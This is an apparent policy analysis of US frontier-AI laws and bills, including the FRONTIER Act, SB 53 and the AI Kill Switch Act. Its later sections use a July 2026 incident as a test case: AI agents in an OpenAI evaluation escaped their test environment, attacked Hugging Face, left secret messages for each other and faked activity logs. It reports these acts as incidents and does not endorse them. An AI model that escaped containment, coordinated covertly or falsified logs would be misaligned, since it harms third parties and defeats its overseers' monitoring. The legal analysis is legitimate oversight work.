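California, New York and Illinois now have closely matched laws on frontier developers, and Congress could override all three. The leading bill to do so is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which a bipartisan group of House members introduced on July 23, 2026. It would replace the state duties with federal ones, whereas most earlier attempts to displace state AI law would have replaced it with little or nothing.

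### Attempts since 2025

In 2025 the House added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A moratorium with no federal scheme behind it might also have failed in court.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs. The FTC's proposed policy statement would interpret existing law, and a court could disagree with that interpretation. The statement would have little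 effect on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those laws require disclosure and don't regulate a model's answers.

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The summary of its legislative framework in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education about AI, but not catastrophic risk.

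The White House had more success with a letter opposing a Utah bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed HB 286, which used the 10^26 threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. If their chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably reach it, they would also have needed a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue. On February 12, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator in the June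 primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. The legislators expected the industry to "weaponize" the freeze in court against state measures generally. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

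Of all these attempts, only the executive order had legal force, and it bound federal officials rather than states or developers. A state can keep enforcing its law until the task force convinces a court that the law is invalid. The order also threatens states' broadband money, which could influence a legislature sooner than a lawsuit would, but California and New York kept their laws, and Illinois passed its own seven months after the order.

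### Three tiers of developer

H.R. 9925 puts one part of the June draft into legislative language, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it, and divides developers into three tiers. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

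| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report before or at each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; disclosure statement |
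| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, with reports at least every six months |

The three states put their heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue in one year. H.R. 9925 would sort companies differently. A laboratory that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would be a large developer under the bill but not in any of the three states. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would be large in all three states but not under the bill. Like the state tests, the bill would leave a rich laboratory with no product in the tier with the lightest duties.

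A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. That is more precise than California's undefined "discover". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The bill's list of incidents resembles California's, but stolen weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, which could cover breaches like the one in July.

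Much of the rest of the bill comes from the state laws it would displace. Its yearly audit of large developers has nearly the same terms as Illinois's, including the developer's right to forbid note-taking. But the federal auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework, while Illinois's auditor must also check transparency reports and whether public statements about risk are true.

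The bill is stricter than the state laws in some ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer couldn't comply by writing whatever it chose. Developers would have to send Commerce unredacted copies of anything they redacted for the public. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count separately, so publishing a framework 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million.

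The disclosure requirement is the provision closest to a licence. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement would contain much the same details as New York's, and Commerce could not reject a complete one over doubts about the model. The fine for operating without a statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. That comes to $3.65 million a year, or less than 0.4 percent of the $1 billion that a large developer has by definition spent. But the attorney general could also seek an injunction, and a court might then stop an unregistered developer's training run until it filed.

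### Licences for auditors

The bill would create licences only for the IVOs that assess very large developers, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant them. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests and measurements, how it would recommend corrections, and how it would update its methods as models change. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

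Besides checking compliance, the IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. None of the state laws has such a standard, but this one may be easy to meet. Suppose an assessor expects a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1 percent chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, a fifth of the expected benefits, so the model passes. Many people would consider that risk unacceptable, particularly if those who bore it weren't the ones who benefited. The IVO would also need to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and two competent assessors' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

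The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. Commerce would receive the opinion within 30 days of the original report. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days.

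A bad assessment from an IVO would not by itself stop a developer from training or releasing a model. The bill requires developers to respond to recommended corrections but doesn't clearly require them to make those corrections. It does require Commerce to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might create that duty. If an IVO found that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, however, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

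Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Competition is also a weakness, since developers would choose their own IVOs and might prefer lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings were far too generous. The bill's main protection is that an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes IVOs immune from liability for catastrophes unless their willful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. Without some immunity, though, few organizations would probably be willing to become IVOs.

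### Emergency orders

The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft contained no power faster than a court injunction. H.R. 9925 would add a faster one by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists, after consulting the Under Secretary, whose agreement isn't necessary.
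2. The developer gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if there is no time for it, but must give written reasons and offer a chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards.
3. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. By default it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs.
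4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold one and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
5. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. If the developer asked for a hearing, the order ends seven days after the decision if that is earlier.
6. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. This requires a full written finding with its factual basis.
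7. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts each time.

A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could have a decision by day 31, and the restriction would end by day 38 unless the Secretary issued a final order. A developer that waited until day 10 might get its decision on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order. The two orders together could last 135 days before any renewal, and the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. The Secretary would have to lift an order sooner if the risk had passed.

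Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. After that, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could block the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

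These limits would make it hard for a company to stall until an emergency has passed, but they would also leave it exposed to a mistaken or politically motivated order for several weeks. The officer who hears the company's objection would work for the Secretary who issued the order. The bill also defines imminent catastrophic risk broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is far off. A court would probably read "imminent" more strictly, but it could not do so while the first order was in effect.

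The Secretary's power to stop a run in its early weeks is less certain. The power extends to "development", but the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that an unfinished run below that number hadn't yet produced a frontier model.

The procedure would also restrain the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat the suspension they had imposed on Anthropic on those grounds, officials would have to make written findings, notify Congress within three days, and let the order expire unless they could justify it again.

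### How the rules could change

Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to write rules on the minimum contents of frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. That schedule is ambitious for an office that doesn't yet exist. After Biden's 2023 order, the department took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule.

Missing the deadline would delay some duties much more than others. Large developers would have to publish frameworks, register and hire compliance auditors a year after enactment, whether or not the rules were ready. The IVO assessments, however, would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first IVO able to take on the work, so an administration that disliked the assessments could postpone them indefinitely by not licensing any IVOs. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the rules would be due on December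 28. If Commerce then issued the first licence a month later, very large developers would have until late January 2029 to hire an IVO.

Once in place, the technical rules could change fairly easily. Commerce would have to review the framework requirements every year and revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. Auditors could therefore replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress.

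The thresholds would be much less flexible. The Under Secretary would review them at least every two years and could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, but could not lower any of them. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Raising the figures makes sense when inflation or cheaper chips bring in companies whose models pose little danger. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computation and are therefore a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became able to help someone build a biological weapon, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover it.

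One argument for allowing an agency only to raise the threshold is that Congress would keep control over which companies the law burdens, and the agency couldn't extend its own reach. SB 1047 would have let an agency move the threshold in either direction with a board's approval, which would have addressed the same concern while still allowing the rule to cover smaller dangerous models.

### What the states would lose

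Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the sponsors are targeting. The June draft would have displaced a wider range of state laws, but only for three years. The July bill sets no end date.

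States would keep their laws on child safety, on their own purchases of AI and on how businesses and individuals use it, along with general laws that don't single out AI developers. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports. They could also sue developers for violating the federal law, though their suits would pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

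The wording leaves room for lawsuits. A state could argue that a law already in force doesn't impose a "new" obligation, despite what the sponsors intended. The clause also seems not to cover some of the strictest measures a state might pass. New York's abandoned ban on releasing unsafe models wasn't a disclosure, audit or reporting requirement, so on a literal reading the state could revive it. Developers would reply that such a ban conflicts with the federal system as a whole, and they might well win. But it would be odd for Congress to displace the mild state laws and leave the harsh ones to the courts.

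On incident reporting, by contrast, the clause is broader than the federal duties would be. It covers incidents involving any AI model, while developers would owe federal reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state therefore couldn't require a company to report the theft of a smaller model, even though no federal law would require a report either.

The timing creates another gap. Section 9 has no delayed start date, so states would apparently have to stop enforcing their framework requirements on the day of enactment, up to a year before the federal ones began. Incident reporting could lapse for up to 180 days while Commerce built its reporting system. Congress could easily avoid this by tying the end of each state duty to the start of its federal replacement.

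The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident through the new federal system, but it wouldn't protect employees from being fired for doing so. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* therefore isn't quite accurate when it objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from being fired across the whole industry, and a forum essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called this the draft's best provision and proposed restoring it. State whistleblower laws would probably survive Section 9, so an employee's protection would depend on where they worked.

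### Trahan's revision

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released an outline of a new version. It would turn the ceiling into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Her office promised the full text but had released none of it by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Recursive self-improvement here means AI helping to develop its successors with little human involvement.

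The Sanders–Casar bill would restrict similar work and punish violations with prison terms, so it has to define precisely which research is unlawful. A disclosure requirement can use a looser definition, because a company that is unsure can report anyway. The audits might also produce the outside measurements of AI-led research that are missing today.

Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. He had said the July bill was meant partly to give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to its summary, the bill would set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state regulations, but a floor gives up much of that uniformity.

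It would also raise the question of how to compare two laws. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incident reports, which is weaker than the 72 hours in H.R. 9925, but it imposes framework duties on some companies that would fall outside the federal large tier. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. The second approach seems more workable, though developers would then face a mixture of federal and state duties. New York and Illinois could reduce the overlap by accepting federal reports in place of their own, as their laws already allow. H.R. 9925 looks more likely to qualify for this than the June draft did, because it has a 72-hour deadline and a yearly audit.

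### The arguments over preemption

Industry's main argument for preemption is consistency. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade association CCIA, told a Washington panel on December 1 that preemption isn't a goal in itself and that companies want one standard in all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and could push some services out of difficult states. He cited laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can collect to do it.

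That conflict is real, but it has little to do with frontier safety laws, which do not apply to small businesses and are very similar to each other. CCIA's estimate that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 has the same problem. It covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025, and it depends on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Preempting three laws that apply to a handful of developers would save a tiny part of the total at most.

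Schruers made a stronger point when he said lawmakers must first decide what an audit should measure and against which standard. H.R. 9925 would leave most of those decisions to Commerce and the IVOs, and its cost-benefit test doesn't settle either question.

State legislators reply that they acted because Congress didn't. Fiefia told the same panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on, and the bill's borrowing from New York and Illinois supports him. He also objected to the June draft's three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to H.R. 9925 as introduced, which would displace state laws permanently. But Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and those risks are the main subject of Section 9. His position therefore supports a narrow federal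 law more than it might seem to, provided the federal duties are strong and take effect.

Safety and privacy groups disagree about how much to accept. ARI considers H.R. 9925 an improvement on the June draft but opposes its preemption of state safeguards. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, another panelist, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. His position is close to Trahan's new outline. If the federal standard matched the strongest state law, a floor and a ceiling would have nearly the same effect at first. They would differ later, when a state responded to a new danger before Congress did.

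### Prospects in the next Congress

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action as of September. By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before it lapses in January, Trahan and Obernolte would have to reintroduce it together or offer competing versions.

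Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump could veto the bill, and an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. On present numbers, that means at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Obernolte's support therefore matters more than the size of the House majority suggests. A floor is also hard to reconcile with the "minimally burdensome" standard the White House asked for in March.

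The bill also faces competing proposals. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act that would make developers keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. It would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, while H.R. 9925 would let the Commerce Secretary act before an incident occurs. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has written a framework that would require developers to report loss of control over AI agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in November and will be able to vote on whether Congress displaces that law.

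Democratic leaders have not settled who would handle this legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their authority. AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should preempt state ones.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP she saw "real dealmaking potential" because the public had become more engaged and states had put pressure on Congress. The three speakers on the Washington panel were more cautious. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect a president to sign one in that time.

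## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the laws

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents (programs that choose their own steps towards a goal) running on those models escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. About 700 agents took part. No injuries have been publicly reported.

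California's SB 53 had been in force for a little over six months when the breach occurred. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

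### Why California didn't require a report

Three of the four parts of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident clearly don't cover the breach. Two of them, on model weights and loss of control, require death or injury, and the agents hurt nobody. The part on loss of control otherwise fits the events well, since the agents went far outside the limits OpenAI had set.

The breach falls short of the definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) only in scale. The law lists the kinds of conduct that can create such a risk, and two closely match the breach: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. But nothing reported about the breach suggests harm on the scale the law requires, which is over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

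The part on deception is harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a deceptive way to subvert the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could cite the exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". But a test that prompts models to hack isn't obviously designed to make them falsify records, so the exception may not apply.

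The remaining condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that agents trying to steal test answers were nowhere near killing 50 people, and critics could respond that hundreds of agents working together without their developer's knowledge are about as clear a warning as anyone is likely to get. SB 53 sets no standard for choosing between these views, and the developer makes the first judgement because it decides whether to file.

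METR published its findings in late August, after Snow testified, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for his office still defended the result in September, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement, as reported, addresses the deception clause.

The breach fell outside California's reporting duty mainly because it did not meet the requirement of physical injury. The exception for evaluations applies only to deception, though Mission Local describes it as covering all incidents. If an escaped agent had injured someone during the same test, OpenAI would have had to report it to California. Using an unreleased model did not exempt OpenAI either, since the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use.

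Legislators added that requirement to the clauses on weights and loss of control only in the final amendments in 2025, according to the forum explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A California Legislature floor analysis says the amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", and Winshell reported at the time that lawmakers had weakened the duty to report hacking. Under the earlier wording, the loss of control in July would apparently have been reportable by itself.

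The amendment is also hard to reconcile with the law's stated purpose. In its findings, the California Legislature wrote that timely reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Reports that arrive only after someone is hurt provide much less of that benefit. Another finding refers to monitoring "post-deployment impacts", which suggests the drafters were thinking mostly of released products.

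### New York, Illinois and the older bills

Neither New York's law nor Illinois's was in force, although Governor Pritzker had signed the Illinois act only days before the attack.

Earlier start dates in New York and Illinois would have changed little, because both states' texts repeat California's four-part definition. The breach would still have qualified only if the deception clause applied. If it did, a report would have been due on July 24 in New York and Illinois and on August 5 in California, counting from July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its role. Illinois would also have required OpenAI to notify the attorney general directly.

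When the reporting deadline starts could matter more than how long it is. In New York and Illinois, it starts when a developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That wording would make it harder for a company to argue that the deadline started only after it had finished investigating. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local.

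The bills that the states abandoned would have been more likely to cover the breach. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have applied because it defined an incident more broadly. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, as that bill required. New York's original text listed a similarly wide range of incidents. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* noted in 2025 that the New York bill would require reports of potential serious harm before any incident happened.

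In 2024, eight California members of Congress urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the breach that they didn't regret opposing the bill. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate these risks.

### Two federal bills from the same day

House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The two bills would treat a breach like this one very differently.

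The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the bill counts loss of control as an incident even if it causes no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment, though its author isn't a lawyer. The bill's exception for tests applies to deception, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model escaped.

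A developer could still argue that it never lost control, because the agents ran on its own machines and it could have switched them off. Control would then mean the ability to stop a system, whereas in the essay it means keeping the system within its limits. The House bill's definition of catastrophic risk favours the essay's meaning, because it refers to a model "evading control" of its developer, which a model can do for weeks before anyone stops it. Requiring reports on this broad basis might bring the Commerce Department many trivial escapes, but California's attorney general has counted about 80 incidents at OpenAI, a number a federal office could handle.

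Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives in 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report "covered incidents" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. A company that defied a shutdown order from the department could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Companies would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order but would have to obey it in the meantime.

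Rep. Ted Lieu has used the breach to argue for his bill, saying in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced models are already hacking other companies. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and its definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the exclusion.

Exempting tests makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into hiding their abilities or resisting shutdown. If every successful provocation counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less. SB 53 exempts only deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit, while the Kill Switch Act would exempt any unexpected behavior during any structured test.

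The more natural reading is that the exclusion applies, because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" and the agents were still trying to complete the test when they attacked Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue that it doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment that agents have escaped from is no longer controlled. Congress could fix the exclusion by ending it once a system under test affects anyone outside the test.

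The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI's unreleased model had no customers and no revenue. The company's other model was public, but if "technology" means a particular model, the bill wouldn't cover even a public one until the year after it first earned $500 million. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the rules, could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. The agency couldn't remove the exclusion for testing, because the bill doesn't let it determine which incidents count, although Roll Call reported that it would.

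When the bill was drafted probably explains these limits. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, and the sponsors seem to have been thinking of products that misbehave after customers get them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus from January, wanted it passed before this Congress ends.

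A duty to keep a shutdown switch might not have helped much in July. OpenAI was running the test on its own systems and could presumably have stopped it, but nobody there seems to have recognised the signs in time.

| Law or bill | Status at the time of the breach | Would OpenAI have owed a report? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state | No injury or catastrophic damage; the deception clause is arguable |
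| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed, starts January 1, 2027 | Same answer as California | Same definition |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, starts January 1, 2027 | Same answer as California | Same definition |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Probably | Failures of control count without injury |
| New York RAISE Act, first text | Repealed in March 2026 | Probably | Wider list of incidents |
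| FRONTIER Act | Not yet introduced | Probably | Loss of control counts without harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Drafted, not yet introduced | Probably not | Excludes structured testing and systems not offered to third parties |

### From OpenAI's request to the White House accord

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes the company as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models getting around internal security.

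This wording describes the Hugging Face breach well and requires no injury, but it follows that one case very closely. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Taking over a website doesn't necessarily expose confidential information, so a similar incident could fall outside OpenAI's proposed definition. The proposal, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also refers to monitoring and doesn't explicitly mention reports to the state. (Engadget says OpenAI opposed "the bill in 2024", which must mean SB 1047, because Wiener didn't introduce SB 53 until 2025.)

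Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". Any update will take a while, because California's legislature can't pass ordinary bills after August in even-numbered years, and OpenAI made its request ten days before that deadline. Newsom instead issued an executive order on September 18 that sped up the rules for auditors. The order also called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It didn't change which incidents companies must report.

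On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Sundar Pichai for Google. The text describes the accord as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", and the companies promise "robust internal controls". No agency can enforce the accord, but a company that advertises strong controls and doesn't have them could face a claim for misleading the public.

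### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without SB 53. By early September he had announced a formal investigation of the breach, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. In its press release, the California Department of Justice described a broader inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models. Bonta said developers have a responsibility to prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release.

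California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. The legal grounds are public nuisance and unfair competition.

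In California, a public nuisance is broadly something that endangers health or interferes with the use of property, and that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The claim is old and flexible. In 2017, a state appeals court upheld nuisance liability against three former makers of lead paint. Bonta's main difficulty will probably be the number of people affected, because the July attack struck one company. He appears to argue that the breach is part of a pattern. Grande (2026) reports that the complaint calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other incidents, though Bonta's own statement counts Hugging Face among the 80. A judge would have to decide whether these incidents together endanger the public or are separate injuries for the victims to sue over.

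California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI's alleged assurances about its testing could violate it if they were likely to mislead people. The law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations could bring $200,000 in penalties, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could greatly raise the total. But a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

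OpenAI answered that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July and that the suit "appears to single out" one company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it doesn't help OpenAI much on foreseeability, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

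OpenAI might also argue that California's legislature has already decided which incidents matter and left this one out, but this defence looks weak. The state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct the legislature has permitted, but it distinguished permitting conduct from failing to prohibit it. SB 53 excuses a company from reporting some incidents but doesn't permit the incidents themselves.

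### Whether general law filled the gap

The lawsuit is the best evidence that California didn't need a special statute to respond. Bonta filed it 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Nuisance and unfair competition law have no compute threshold and no exception for tests or unreleased models, so they fit this case better than any of the AI laws in the table. The federal action that led Anthropic to suspend access to its models in June also used a general power. According to Roll Call, the Commerce Department had placed export controls on two of the models, and it lifted the controls later that month.

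The July attack also became public quickly. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, OpenAI admitted its role within days, and outside researchers published a detailed report in August. California's incident reports are confidential and give the state no power over the model, and a timely report of the attack might not have told officials much more than they could read in the news.

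But OpenAI chose what researchers could examine, which limited what the public learned. The company restricted METR and another group, Redwood Research, to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. Members of Congress demanded key records and got little. An attorney general can subpoena such records, but only after learning of an incident.

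An incident can stay hidden for months when neither the victim nor the developer publicises it. The hijacking of the German website happened in May and became public only in September, through the press. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve.

For this reason, the reporting laws' failure probably mattered more in May than in July. OpenAI had already detected irregular activity, and its agents had apparently been breaking out for months before they attacked Hugging Face. If SB 53 had kept its broader clause on loss of control, the state might have received a warning weeks before the attack. The state couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. Still, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, says the company seems to have continued "business as usual" despite the warning signs. That would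 have been harder with a report on file at a state agency.

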